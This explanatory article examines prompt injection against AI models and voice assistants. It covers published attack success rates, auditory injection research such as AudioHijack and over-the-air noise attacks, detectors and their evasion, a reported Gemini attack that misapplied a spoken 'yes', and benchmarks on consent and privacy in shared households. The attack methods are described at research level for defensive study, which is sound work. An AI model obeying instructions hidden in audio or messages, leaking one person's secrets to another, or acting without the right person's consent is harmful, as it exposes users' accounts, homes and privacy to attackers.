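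| Model | Attacker and setting | Extra safeguards | Single attempts that succeeded | Success at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 attacks from a competition | No | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same 1,130 attacks | Possibly | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A larger set of 1,810 attacks | Not stated | Not stated | 27.0% within 15 attempts |
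| GPT-6 Astra | The same 1,810 attacks | Yes | Not stated | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Adaptive program, coding tasks | No | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Adaptive program, coding tasks | Yes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Professional testers, web browser | No | 3.70% | 11 of 129 scenarios within 10 attempts |
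| Claude Opus 5 | Professional testers, web browser | Yes | 0% | 0 of 129 scenarios within 10 attempts |

The Opus 5 rows show results with extended reasoning. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not directly comparable because Astra was tested on a larger set of attacks. That set was evidently harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 20.0% on the smaller set to 27.0% on the larger one. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's on the smaller set, and Astra's was about a third of Sol's on the larger one. Opus 5 therefore looks more resistant than Astra, but a fair comparison would need both models tested on the same set with the same safeguards.

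OpenAI also reports results against its own automated attacker, which it uses in both training and testing. Astra withstood 99.79% of the indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for Sol. Training against the same attacker may have improved these results.

Opus 5 resists prompt injection much better than older models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model, which Anthropic released in November 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. In February 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200, or 57.1% within 200 with safeguards. The last two figures would correspond to 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, the number Anthropic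 used in a later test. By July, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in only one of the 14 scenarios in that later test.

The setting matters as much as the model. The same Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test. Against Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, 0.45% of attempts succeeded in coding, but 29.7% succeeded in the browser when the model had no extra safeguards.

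### What a low rate guarantees

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

In the coding test, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or about 45 of 8,000. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in about 67% of scenarios, or 27 of the 40. Successes occurred in only 13. The model was apparently solid in most scenarios and repeatedly vulnerable in a few, so the overall average makes it look slightly worse than it was in the former and much better than it was in the latter.

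An average over many attack texts can mislead in the same way. Suppose an attacker has 500 texts, and 499 never work but one works on every assistant of a certain make. The average success rate is only 0.2%, but an attacker who finds the working text will use only that one, and every household with that assistant is exposed until the maker responds. The calendar text that worked in 94.6% of conversations with Gemini 2.5 shows that a single text can work almost every time.

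No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, but even if these were a random sample of real attacks, the true rate could still be up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at the usual 95% confidence. They are not a random sample, since real attackers will write texts that Anthropic's testers did not think of. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* sets the result beside OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. The two are compatible, because a model can pass every test so far and still have no enforced separation between instructions and data.

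A low success rate means that the attacks in the test mostly fail against that model in that setting. Someone who copies an old injection from the internet will probably fail against Opus 5, and a capable attacker will need more attempts. Anthropic points out that its adaptive attackers could practise on the test scenarios, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. However, the coding attacker had practised on earlier models, so it was not fully adapted to Opus 5.

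The kitchen assistant's owner also has to weigh the rate against the harm a successful attack would do. A 2% chance that somebody can make the assistant read out an advertisement is a nuisance, but the same chance that somebody can make it unlock the front door would be hard to accept. The owner would then have good reason to want a protection that does not depend on the model's judgement. Shi and colleagues recommend such protections in addition to training, and say that nobody should rely on training alone.

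The published rates also come from agents that write code, operate computers and browse the web. Neither system card gives an injection rate for a spoken assistant in a home, where several people talk to it and much of the content is private messages. Shi and colleagues tested mostly text and left attacks through sound and images to future work.

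## Instructions hidden in audio the assistant listens to

Suppose the plumber leaves a voice message instead of writing, and the adult says, "Listen to what he sent and tell me what he wants." If something in the recording makes the assistant act against her wishes, the plumber has carried out an *auditory prompt injection*. The term covers prompt injection through any sound that a user gives the assistant to analyse or that the assistant happens to pick up. The instruction can be ordinary speech, which the adult would understand if she played the message herself, or small changes to the recording that people hear as noise or echo, if they notice them at all.

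### Jailbreaks and false transcripts

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditory prompt injection from audio jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so he controls the whole input and has nobody to hide from. An injection attacker controls only the recording, doesn't know what the user will ask about it, and fails if the user becomes suspicious.

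*Adversarial examples* against speech recognition predate attacks on audio-language models. They are recordings altered so that a transcriber writes the wrong words or a classifier picks the wrong label. The attacker usually controlled the whole input and needed only one wrong output. An audio-language model composes an open-ended answer from the recording, the user's request and the rest of the conversation, so an attacker who supplies only the recording has to steer a whole response from one part of the input.

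### One kind of input for two purposes

Sound is data for an audio-language model when a user attaches a clip and types "What instrument is this?", but it is an instruction when the user speaks to the assistant. A spoken request about a recording contains both, and the model processes them with the same components. Because developers train the model to follow spoken instructions, it may also follow instructions spoken in a clip that it should only describe.

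Software can mark an attached file as a file. But when a microphone picks up a user talking over a video on her laptop, the two sounds must be separated before software can mark which one came from the video.

Chen and colleagues list several ways outside audio can reach an assistant. Users upload songs, videos and recorded conversations. In an online meeting with an AI note-taker, every participant can contribute sound. Some self-hosted agents also fetch media from messages and web pages on their own, so the user may not know that the assistant has processed a recording.

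### A proof of concept in 2023

In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023), Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues showed that instructions hidden in audio can change a model's replies. They gave altered recordings to PandaGPT, an open model that accepts text, images and sound, and asked it, "Can you describe this sound?" One recording made PandaGPT reply with a phishing message. Another made it mention Italy in its later answers.

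The second attack used the conversation history. The altered recording made PandaGPT state the attacker's instruction in its first reply. That reply stayed in the conversation, and PandaGPT followed the instruction from then on. The attack was not very stealthy, because the user could see the instruction on the screen and would have heard it if the reply had come from a speaker.

The researchers needed PandaGPT's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, to work out how to alter the sound. They gave a few examples without success rates and set no limit on how audible the changes could be. They had also tried adding the instruction to the input openly, but that failed. They suggested that a spoken instruction might work on models trained to understand voice commands. PandaGPT was not trained this way, but a voice assistant has to be.

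### AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues built a general version of the attack, called AudioHijack, and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. The attacker knows the model's weights and can alter a recording, but does not see or control what the user says or types. They tested the attack on 13 open models, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. They prepared each recording using 100 sample requests and tested it on 100 others.

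The first tests covered five kinds of misbehaviour that involve no tools, such as refusing the user's request or giving her a malicious link. Over 13,000 trials, the attacks' average success rate ranged from 84% to 94%, depending on the misbehaviour. Only SpeechGPT resisted reasonably well, with attack success rates of 15% to 42%. It converts sound into a fixed set of 1,000 units, while the other models of that type in the test had more than 16,300. The smaller set gives an attacker less room to make changes.

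Three of the 13 models could use tools, and the researchers gave them a web search, a file downloader, a calendar and email. Average success ranged from 79% to 96%, and was lowest for a two-step task in which the model read the user's calendar and emailed it to someone else. Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral AI, completed this task in 59% of trials, largely because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

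The paper calls the changes imperceptible based on acoustic measurements, but no human subjects took part in the experiments. The measured changes were small, with roughly a 700th to a 1,000th of the recording's power. However, the changes resemble the echo of a room, and the researchers compared each altered recording with a version of the original that already had an echo, so the measurements leave out the echo itself. Someone who knew the original song might notice the echo, but it would seem normal in a voice message from a plumber.

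### How the recording outweighs the request

As a language model generates each word, it assigns weights to the parts of its input, which affect how much each part contributes to that word. This weighting is called *attention*. Chen and colleagues found that a successful recording shifted the model's attention from the user's request to the recording, so the request had less influence on the answer. This helps explain how one recording can work with requests the attacker never anticipated.

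The attack works less often in longer recordings, because the altered part is a smaller share of the audio. In a test on Gemma-3n, a small Google model, the researchers altered 15 seconds of each clip. The attack succeeded 97% of the time in one-minute clips and 58% in ten-minute clips. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clips raised the rate to 89%, so a long podcast can be unsafe even if most of it is harmless.

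### The defences that Chen and colleagues tested

The simplest defence was a prompt that warned the model about injection and showed it examples. For most kinds of misbehaviour, it lowered the attacks' success rate by less than seven percentage points, even though the attacker had prepared the recordings without knowing about the warning. Shi and colleagues had also found that showing Gemini examples of injected text gave it little protection.

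Asking the model to check its own answer against the user's request worked better, but still detected only 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless cases. The check was most useful when the answer was plainly malicious. It almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse a request, presumably because models also refuse requests for legitimate reasons.

The researchers also tested how easily changes to the recording altered the model's output. One method hid part of the sound and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Its equal error rate was between 21% and 36%. WaveGuard, designed for speech recognisers, distorts the recording and compares the results before and after. Adapted to these models, it did only slightly better than guessing.

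The most successful detector compared the model's attention to the recording with its attention to the user's request and flagged unusual patterns, which the attack produced as a side effect. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. The researchers then tested an attacker who knew about the detector and designed recordings to draw less of the model's attention. The detector caught 69% of these attacks and 90% of its alarms were correct, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points.

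Those shares of correct alarms depend on how many attacks the test contained. If half of the recordings were attacks, the detector wrongly flagged about 1.9% of harmless recordings in the first test and 7.7% in the second. If the household's assistant processes 1,000 harmless recordings and five altered ones a year, the detector would raise about 77 false alarms and catch three or four attacks by an attacker who knows about it. The detector also has to read the model's internal weights while the model runs, so it is mainly an option for the model's maker, because a developer who rents the model over the internet normally can't see them.

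### Three commercial models and Microsoft's reply

Chen and colleagues also attacked three models that Microsoft and Mistral offer to developers as online services. For each kind of misbehaviour, they chose 50 attempts that had succeeded on a local copy of a related model and sent the recordings to the services.

| What the recording made the model do | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
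|---|---|---|---|
| Stop processing the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the user's request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Give false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Change its identity | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

Because every attempt had already worked once, these figures measure how well an attack carries over to the commercial service. A real attacker would also discard recordings that failed in testing, so the selection is a fair test of the danger. Anyone can download the weights of the models behind the first two services, or those of close relatives. The researchers prepared the recordings for Voxtral Small on Voxtral-Mini, which has a smaller language model but the same audio encoder, the part that turns sound into numbers. Attacks succeeded less often on Voxtral Small, especially when they had to reproduce an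 exact link.

The attack's main limit is that it needs the model's weights. Chen and colleagues say that recordings still transfer poorly between models, particularly between different families, so their results show little about an assistant whose maker has published neither its weights nor those of a similar model. Where weights are available, the attack takes little effort. Futurism quotes Chen as saying that the signal takes half an hour to prepare and can then be used repeatedly, whatever the user says.

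The same article opens by describing a background video that takes over a smart speaker or a phone, but the researchers did not test that scenario. They gave altered audio data to standalone models and simple agents, and state that they examined no integrated platforms or devices.

The researchers had reported the weaknesses to Mistral and Microsoft. Mistral did not respond to a request for comment. Microsoft thanked the researchers and said that the study used "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that developers often build models into larger applications, and that it offers them tools and guidance for further protection. This is a fair description of the experiment, in which the researchers defined the tools themselves. But Microsoft did not say which of those protections would stop the attack, and the defence tests suggest that a warning in the prompt would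 not.

### Sound played in a room

A hidden signal that works in a file may fail when played aloud, because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all distort it. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2-Audio in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, again with access to the weights. They played a noise from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone and gave the recording to the model. A noise prepared without accounting for the distortion never worked, but one prepared to withstand it made the model write "Hey Qwen" in all ten runs, even when the system's instructions were to ignore background noise.

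This falls well short of taking over an assistant. The phone only recorded the audio, and an attack counted as successful if the model produced a particular phrase. Using audio files directly, the researchers also got the model to write commands to delete calendar events and send money, but no calendar or bank account was connected. They acknowledge leaving out wake-word detection and password checks.

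The recorded noise was also easy to remove. Slightly changing the sampling rate stopped it, as did compressing and rebuilding the sound with Encodec, a neural codec. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who expected these steps could prepare for them. AudioHijack's echo-like changes may be harder to remove, since they apparently remained largely intact after WaveGuard's distortions, which included changes to the sampling rate.

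An attacker without the model's weights can talk over the user. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, mixed a second instruction into recordings of a user's request and tested 11 models with simulated tools. They disguised the instruction in ten ways, including ultrasound, distorted speech, and speech that people can hear but may not follow because it is too fast or in a foreign language. On average, the models carried out the injected instruction 49% of the time. Foreign-language speech succeeded in 72% of trials and whispering in 6%.

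Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable model, following the injected instruction 69% of the time, although it was also among the best at ordinary requests, completing 93% of them when there was no attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed the injected instruction only 27% of the time, but it completed just 42% of ordinary requests. Its resistance was probably due partly to limited ability, as Shi and colleagues had warned about text attacks. Improving how well an assistant understands audio may therefore make this attack easier unless its maker also improves how well it distinguishes whose instructions to follow.

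There is less evidence from real rooms. With the attacker's loudspeaker half a metre away, average success fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it was at a right angle. In a demonstration on a Doubao phone, whose assistant can operate apps, a hidden command made the phone share the user's location by text message. Liu and colleagues say researchers still need to test smart speakers, smart glasses and other phones before generalising from these results.

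Their defence separates the mixed sound into two tracks, compares the voices, and blocks the request if the second track comes from a different speaker and contains meaningful words. It needs no enrolled voice. It cut the success rate of foreign-language commands from 72% to 29% and the success rate of one high-frequency attack from 71% to 2%. It wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests with traffic or a park in the background, but 14% with cafeteria noise and 35% with several people talking in a meeting room. A kitchen at dinner time is closer to the meeting room. The defence would also have little to detect in the plumber's message, where he is the only speaker and the hidden changes need not resemble a second voice.

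### What transcription would remove

A cascaded pipeline could transcribe the plumber's message and give the language model only the text. Developers still use this design widely because it is modular and works with existing text models, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026). It also gives an attacker far fewer ways to influence the language model. A 15-second recording at 16,000 samples a second contains 240,000 numbers, any of which an attacker can adjust, while its transcript has perhaps 40 words, which software or a person can read.

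AudioHijack's changes to the sound would probably not survive transcription in their present form, because the attacker designed them for a language model that takes sound directly. This is an inference, since Chen and colleagues tested only models of that type. To attack a cascade, the attacker would have to make the transcriber write the instruction, which is the older problem of adversarial examples. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) describes commands obscured by noise that voice systems recognise correctly but people do not. A transcriber can therefore produce a clear sentence from a sound in which the adult hears no words.

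| Attack | Likely effect of transcribing first | What the text model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to a recording aimed at an audio-language model | Stops it in its present form | An ordinary or garbled transcript |
| Changes aimed at the transcriber | None | The attacker's sentence |
| Instruction spoken plainly in a voice message | None | The attacker's sentence |
| Foreign or very fast speech under the user's voice | Depends on what the transcriber picks up | Possibly both speakers' words in one request |
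| Ultrasonic command | None, if the microphone turns it into speech | What looks like a request from the user |

When a hidden instruction is plainly spoken, transcription turns it into a text injection, so the software can use the markers and classifiers made for text. But it has to keep the transcript of the message separate from the transcript of the adult's request, which is difficult if both come through one microphone.

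An audio-language model can behave like a cascade without being as well protected. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared such models with cascades built on the same language models, and found that Ultravox was almost indistinguishable from its counterpart. It also found that cascades coped better with background noise, but it did not test security. AudioHijack made a version of Ultravox misuse tools in 86% to 100% of trials. Ultravox may respond to ordinary speech much as a transcriber and a text model would, but an attacker can still use parts of the signal that never become words.

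Transcribing audio discards everything except the words. Wang and colleagues list systems that diagnose machines from their noise as one use of audio-language models, and a transcript would be useless for that. If a user records her rattling boiler and asks the assistant what is wrong with it, the assistant has to process the sound directly.

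## Permission and spoken confirmation

An attack on a voice assistant does harm when the assistant acts on it or reveals information. Before doing either, the assistant can check whether the speaker has permission for the action and ask her to confirm it.

### A child at the front door

The child comes home and says, "Unlock the front door." The assistant matches her voice to her profile and checks that the household's rules let her unlock the door. Neither check establishes that she wants it unlocked now, because she might be telling a friend what she says to the assistant every afternoon.

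*Recognition* establishes who is speaking, *permission* is a standing rule about what that person may do, and *consent* is somebody's agreement to one particular action now. The difference is easy to miss on a phone with one owner. When she unlocks it with her face and presses "pay", the phone has recognised her, she may do anything on it, and pressing the button shows that she consents to the payment. A shared speaker with an open microphone has to check each of the three separately.

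| | What settles it | How it can fail at the front door |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | A voice match, a face or a PIN | A friend who sounds like the child passes as her |
| Permission | A rule that the adults have set | The rule lets her unlock the door at any hour, though the adults only had afternoons in mind |
| Consent | An answer to a question about this action | She says "yes" to a different question |

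The assistant may also need consent from someone other than the speaker. If the adults want it to ask them before acting on a child's requests after dark, the child can't approve her own request at nine in the evening by saying "yes". The assistant has to reach one of the adults.

An assistant can also mistake an ordinary answer for consent. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a customer-service agent designed to avoid this. If the agent needs to know why a customer wants to cancel, her answer supplies only that fact, and the agent must still ask her separately whether to go ahead with the cancellation.

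### Acting on somebody else's behalf

MSI-Bench, which Xiong and colleagues published in September 2026, tests whether models can track such matters in a group conversation. It has 1,152 staged scenes, half in English and half in Mandarin, with two or three synthetic voices and background noise. Each scene ends with a request to the assistant. A model passes a scene only if it meets every criterion, including making the correct tool call where one is required. The researchers tested 12 models in 15 configurations. The table gives English results for four of them.

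| Model | All scenes passed | Requests for another person's action | Withholding information from someone | Spoke before anyone addressed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8% | 76.0% | 85.4% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2% | 79.2% | 67.7% | 48.2% |
| GPT Realtime 2.1, higher reasoning setting | 58.3% | 86.5% | 82.3% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 34.0% | 63.5% | 57.3% | 92.2% |

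In the scenes about another person's action, somebody asks for something that another speaker controls, and that speaker has approved it, refused it or not decided. For instance, the child might ask for ten pounds from her mother's account after her mother has said "yes, ten", "not this week" or "I'll think about it". The assistant should pay only after the "yes", and only ten pounds. If the mother is undecided, it should check with her.

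GPT Realtime 2.1 did best here, but it failed 13 of the 96 English scenes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best overall, failed 23. Not all of these failures are dangerous, since a model also fails if it refuses something the person in charge has approved. It is more worrying that open models went ahead in 28.6% of cases where the person in charge had said nothing either way.

Xiong and colleagues tested how often models speak out of turn by cutting scenes off while the people were still talking to each other, so that the right response was to stay silent. Gemini 3.5 Flash came second overall but answered in nearly half of these trials. All the open models except Qwen2-Audio answered in at least two thirds. Qwen2-Audio answered in 5.7%, but only because it seldom answered anything. A buyer therefore can't assume that an assistant that answers well will also stay silent when nobody is talking to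 it.

### Hearing who spoke and deciding what to do

A model may pay the child because it mistook her voice for her mother's, or because it identified her correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. To separate these errors, Xiong and colleagues replaced the audio with a transcript that named each speaker. They tested nine configurations this way, on the scenes about another person's action and the scenes about withholding information.

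With the transcript, the open model Gemma 4-12B rose from 42.7% to 84.4% on the first group and from 38.5% to 85.4% on the second, so its main difficulty had been hearing who said what. The two Gemini models gained at most 10.4 percentage points and still failed between 10% and 22% of the scenes, so most of their remaining errors were in deciding what to do. Even with transcripts, the open models still treated silence as consent at a rate of 33.3%.

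Some of those remaining failures may be grading errors. Another language model did the grading, and people who checked a sample agreed with it on 83% of individual criteria and with one another on 79%, so it was about as consistent as human grading. The voices and scripts were also synthetic, and real family conversation is less orderly.

Better microphones and speaker labels would therefore fix only part of the household's problem. Ordinary software can enforce a fixed rule, such as the one against the child sending money, by checking the speaker's label before running a tool call. But a model has to interpret what the mother meant by "yes, ten", because the meaning can only be found in the conversation. Given the failure rates in *MSI-Bench*, the software should probably ask the mother directly before sending any money.

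### Keeping one person's information from another

Permission also covers what the assistant may tell people. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model keeps one speaker's secret from another. In each dialogue, someone tells the assistant something private, and later that person or someone else asks about it. The dataset contains 7,107 items and nearly 33 hours of synthetic English and Chinese speech.

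The easiest task is to obey an instruction to tell nobody. In a harder one, the speaker says something like "let's keep this between us", so the model should answer her and refuse everyone else. In the hardest, she gives no instruction, and the model has to infer from the content that something is private, such as a worry about medical results. Random guessing would be right about half the time on the last two tasks.

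Most of the open models did no better than that. On the English dialogues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 76% of the time when the speaker had asked for secrecy, and it revealed about 23% of the secrets it should have withheld. When the speaker had not asked for secrecy, it was right 66% of the time and revealed about 31% of those secrets. Volunteers also recorded 586 of the utterances in their own voices, and the results on those recordings were similar.

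The models could follow the conversations well enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 98.7% of one person's questions about ordinary facts that another had mentioned. Knowing who had spoken prevented many errors, but not all. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on the task with an explicit request for secrecy rose from 66% to 88% when it received text with correct speaker labels instead of audio.

Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that a permission system outside the model can't solve this. Such a system would need every possible speaker to register in advance, or it would have to keep each person's history separate. With separate histories, the assistant could not tell the second adult how long is left on the first adult's pasta timer. This is a good argument for letting the model judge small matters that people share casually. It is less convincing for medical results or bank balances, where an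 unnecessary refusal does little harm. The researchers trained their own model, which scored 84% on the task with the explicit request, but this fell to 78% when the second speaker's voice resembled the first speaker's, as voices in one family often do.

A person may also reveal something without knowing that an assistant is listening. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces SH-Bench, a benchmark for this case. Its test set has 200 recordings of a main speaker with a bystander in the background, and ten multiple-choice questions about each. In half of the recordings, pairs of volunteers act out everyday scenes, such as a conversation in a café or a shared living room. The other half are mixes of recordings from real meetings.

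Zhan and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to listen only to the main speaker, so it should have chosen "I don't know" for every question about the bystander. It did so 59.2% of the time, and 45.6% of the time without a description of what the main speaker was talking about. A cascade that separated the voices, transcribed the main one and passed the text to GPT-4o gave that answer only 49.1% of the time, so transcription alone did not protect the bystander.

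Training helped far more. Two open models that Zhan and colleagues trained for this purpose chose "I don't know" in 93.8% and 96.1% of cases. But when the researchers removed that option, one of the models still picked the correct answer about the bystander 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. An attacker who got round the refusal might therefore still extract what a bystander said. The training also assumes a single main speaker, whereas a kitchen assistant should listen to several people.

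### Voice agents that can reach accounts

The consequences are more serious when the assistant can open someone's records. Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Aegis*, set up simulated voice agents for a bank's call centre, an IT help desk and a delivery company. Another language model played the attacker. It posed as one of five characters, such as an impatient customer or a helpless elderly caller, and had up to ten turns to manipulate the agent.

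The researchers compared giving the agent direct access to customer records with having it query a software layer that returned results without showing it the records. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across seven models from the GPT-4o, Gemini and Qwen families.

| What the attacker tried to do | Agent reads the records | Agent can only send queries |
|---|---|---|
| Get past the identity check | 9.2% to 18.0% | 0% |
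| Extract private information | 13.6% to 27.8% | 0% |
| Gain powers the caller should not have | 6.4% to 27.8% | 3.2% to 14.8% |
| Plant false instructions or records | 3.6% to 18.8% | 7.2% to 15.2% |
| Waste the agent's time | 36.8% to 71.8% | 44.8% to 71.2% |

A caller can try to persuade an agent that sees a customer's record to reveal it, but an agent that never receives the record has much less to reveal. The zeros are impressive, but they don't show that the identity check was unbreakable. The design allows for only about 50 attempts per model on each goal, and human callers were better than synthetic ones at getting past the check when the agent could read the records.

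The other attacks still worked because they depended on the agent's judgement. A bank customer who passes the identity check may still try to talk the agent into a higher credit limit, and hiding the records doesn't prevent that. Planting false instructions even became easier on five of the seven models. The bank would have to enforce the limit in software that the agent can't overrule. Most of these models were at least a year old by 2026, and newer ones may resist persuasion better, but a limit enforced in software would hold whichever model the bank used.

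### What a spoken "yes" approves

Makers often handle doubtful actions by having the assistant ask the user first. The protection then depends on the security software applying the user's answer to the same question the user meant to answer. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (June 2026), by the security company SafeBreach, reported that the two questions could differ on Google's Gemini voice assistant.

The attack began with a message that appeared on the victim's phone as an ordinary notification. When the victim asked Gemini to read out notifications, Gemini ended with a harmless question, and the victim said "yes". The security check took the "yes" as the answer to a different question and approved an action that the victim had not heard mentioned. In demonstrations, SafeBreach used such replies to open connected windows, start a Zoom call that streamed the victim's video and save false information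 in Gemini's long-term memory.

Speaker verification would not have helped, because the "yes" came from the real user, answering the assistant live. She had agreed to something other than what the assistant did. Google had already tightened Gemini's defences after *Invitation Is All You Need!*, and the newer attack got past a check for the user's consent.

SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025. Google confirmed on 14 November that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the attacks. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* calls the flaw especially concerning for people who use Gemini hands-free, for example while driving. A driver who can't look at the phone has to rely on the spoken question alone.

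The improved classifier stops the reported attacks, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that a "yes" refers to the question the user heard. New text that gets past the classifier might exploit the same gap, unless Google has also changed how Gemini links a reply to an action. SafeBreach doesn't mention such a change in its account.

### A confirmation worth relying on

The mismatch could arise because the model helped produce the question that the security check used to judge the user's answer. Anyone who could influence the model could therefore influence what the "yes" seemed to mean. In *Authorization Closure Graph*, a separate program called the mediator writes the question from the pending action. If the model is about to unlock the front door, the mediator asks the user about unlocking the front door, whatever the model has been saying.

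In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested how well language models approve or refuse an agent's actions when the description comes from the agent and when it comes from trusted software. In one example, an agent was about to send an email with an extra recipient that its description left out. All fifteen models approved the email based on the agent's description, but refused it when trusted software listed the recipients. Across all the attacks, the models caught 30% with the agent's description and 98% with the trusted one. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that looked slightly odd, though the researchers attribute most of those refusals to a flaw in their test material.

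The figures show that even a careful approver can't catch what the question hides. No people took part in these experiments, so the figures don't predict how often a tired parent would notice an extra recipient.

The user must also perceive the whole question, so a kitchen speaker has to say aloud everything that the approval will cover. "Shall I go ahead?" is too vague, and a user in the kitchen can't see an amount that appears only on a phone in another room. A better question would be "Pay Northside Plumbing eighty pounds from the joint account?" The payment software should take the payee's name from the bank or the family's contacts, because the plumber chose the name in his message.

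Finally, the approval has to apply to that payment and no other. European rules for online payments already require this under the name *dynamic linking*. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and a change to either cancels the approval. Kodathala and colleagues extend the idea to every detail of an action. Their software writes the pending action as a record in a fixed format, $\Delta$, and computes from it a short fingerprint, $h(\Delta)$, that in practice changes whenever any detail changes. After the user approves $\Delta$, the software carries out an action $\Delta'$ only if

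$$h(\Delta')=h(\Delta),\qquad t\le t_{\text{expiry}},\qquad n=0$$

Here $t$ is the current time and $n$ is the number of previous uses of the approval. If the adult says "eighty" and then corrects herself to "sixty", the fingerprint no longer matches and the software has to ask again. An approval to unlock the door at four o'clock isn't valid at midnight.

Current products often fail to keep an approval tied to the action the user approved. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software frameworks for running AI agents and could test for this in eight. In four of those, something could still change the action after the user had approved it.

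Having software write the question also helps when someone later disputes a payment. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of telephone agents that handle customer accounts, checks whether the agent stated the right amount before the customer agreed. This was hard to check from a transcript, partly because agents say amounts in several ways, such as "sixty-five fifty-two". Both a conventional program and a language model made mistakes when checking. A system that writes the question itself can store the exact amount, so nobody has to reconstruct it from speech.

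The assistant must also identify who answered. A guest or a television might say "yes", and Esposito and colleagues got an Echo to say "yes" to itself. Because one syllable is too short for a reliable voice match, the assistant could ask the adult to repeat the essential words, as in "yes, pay Northside eighty pounds". This would also show that she had understood the amount, though it would not stop a good clone of her voice.

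### Approving too much, one step at a time

Even an accurate confirmation question can lead to a bad decision if it covers only one action. Suppose the adult has told the assistant not to spend more than £100 on the plumber this month. She approves £80 on Monday, forgets about it, and approves £40 on Friday. Both questions were accurate, but the payments total £120, which is over her limit.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this with an approval screen that shows the combined effect of the next action and earlier ones. In the kitchen, the assistant might say, "This would bring the plumber's total to £120, and you set a limit of £100." Compared with a log containing the same evidence, the screen was associated with fewer unsafe approvals, better understanding and faster decisions. The study was small, so the difference in unsafe approvals remains uncertain.

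The number of confirmation requests also matters. If a distracted adult wrongly approves 5% of unexpected requests, each independently, an attacker who can trigger 14 of them has a 51% chance of at least one approval. A limit of three requests reduces this to 14%. Kodathala and colleagues found that flooding a simulated human approver with requests still worked 45% to 60% of the time against their own system, which limits requests. Asking for confirmation every time someone switches a light would make wrongful approvals more likely.

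### Phones, screens and busy hands

When the adult confirms on her phone, she can read the payee and the amount at her own pace, and somebody who plays a cloned voice in the kitchen can't press the button. The phone is a *second factor*, a separate proof of identity that an attacker who has defeated the first should not also control.

A code sent to a user's phone offers less protection if the message doesn't state what the code is for, because the user might read it out to approve one action while the assistant uses it for another. A spoken PIN has the same weakness, and anyone nearby can hear it. Even a *passkey*, a cryptographic key that the phone uses to sign an approval, doesn't guarantee that the screen showed the right action, so the software that draws the screen must also be trustworthy.

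Moving the question to a phone may also add less protection than expected. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, a second device gave no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the machine running the agent. Protection depended mostly on who wrote the question and whether the approval applied to only one action. However, the tests covered deceptive agents and did not include cloned voices in a room, so a separate device is probably still worth having for a household worried about voice cloning.

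People often choose a voice assistant because they can't or don't want to use a screen. The adult may have flour on her hands, and a driver should not be reading payment details. The phone can read the confirmation aloud to someone who is blind, provided that its own software produces the words. Someone who can't easily use their hands may have no practical alternative to speech. Esposito's warning about rejecting synthetic voices applies here too, since some disabled people would use one to say "yes".

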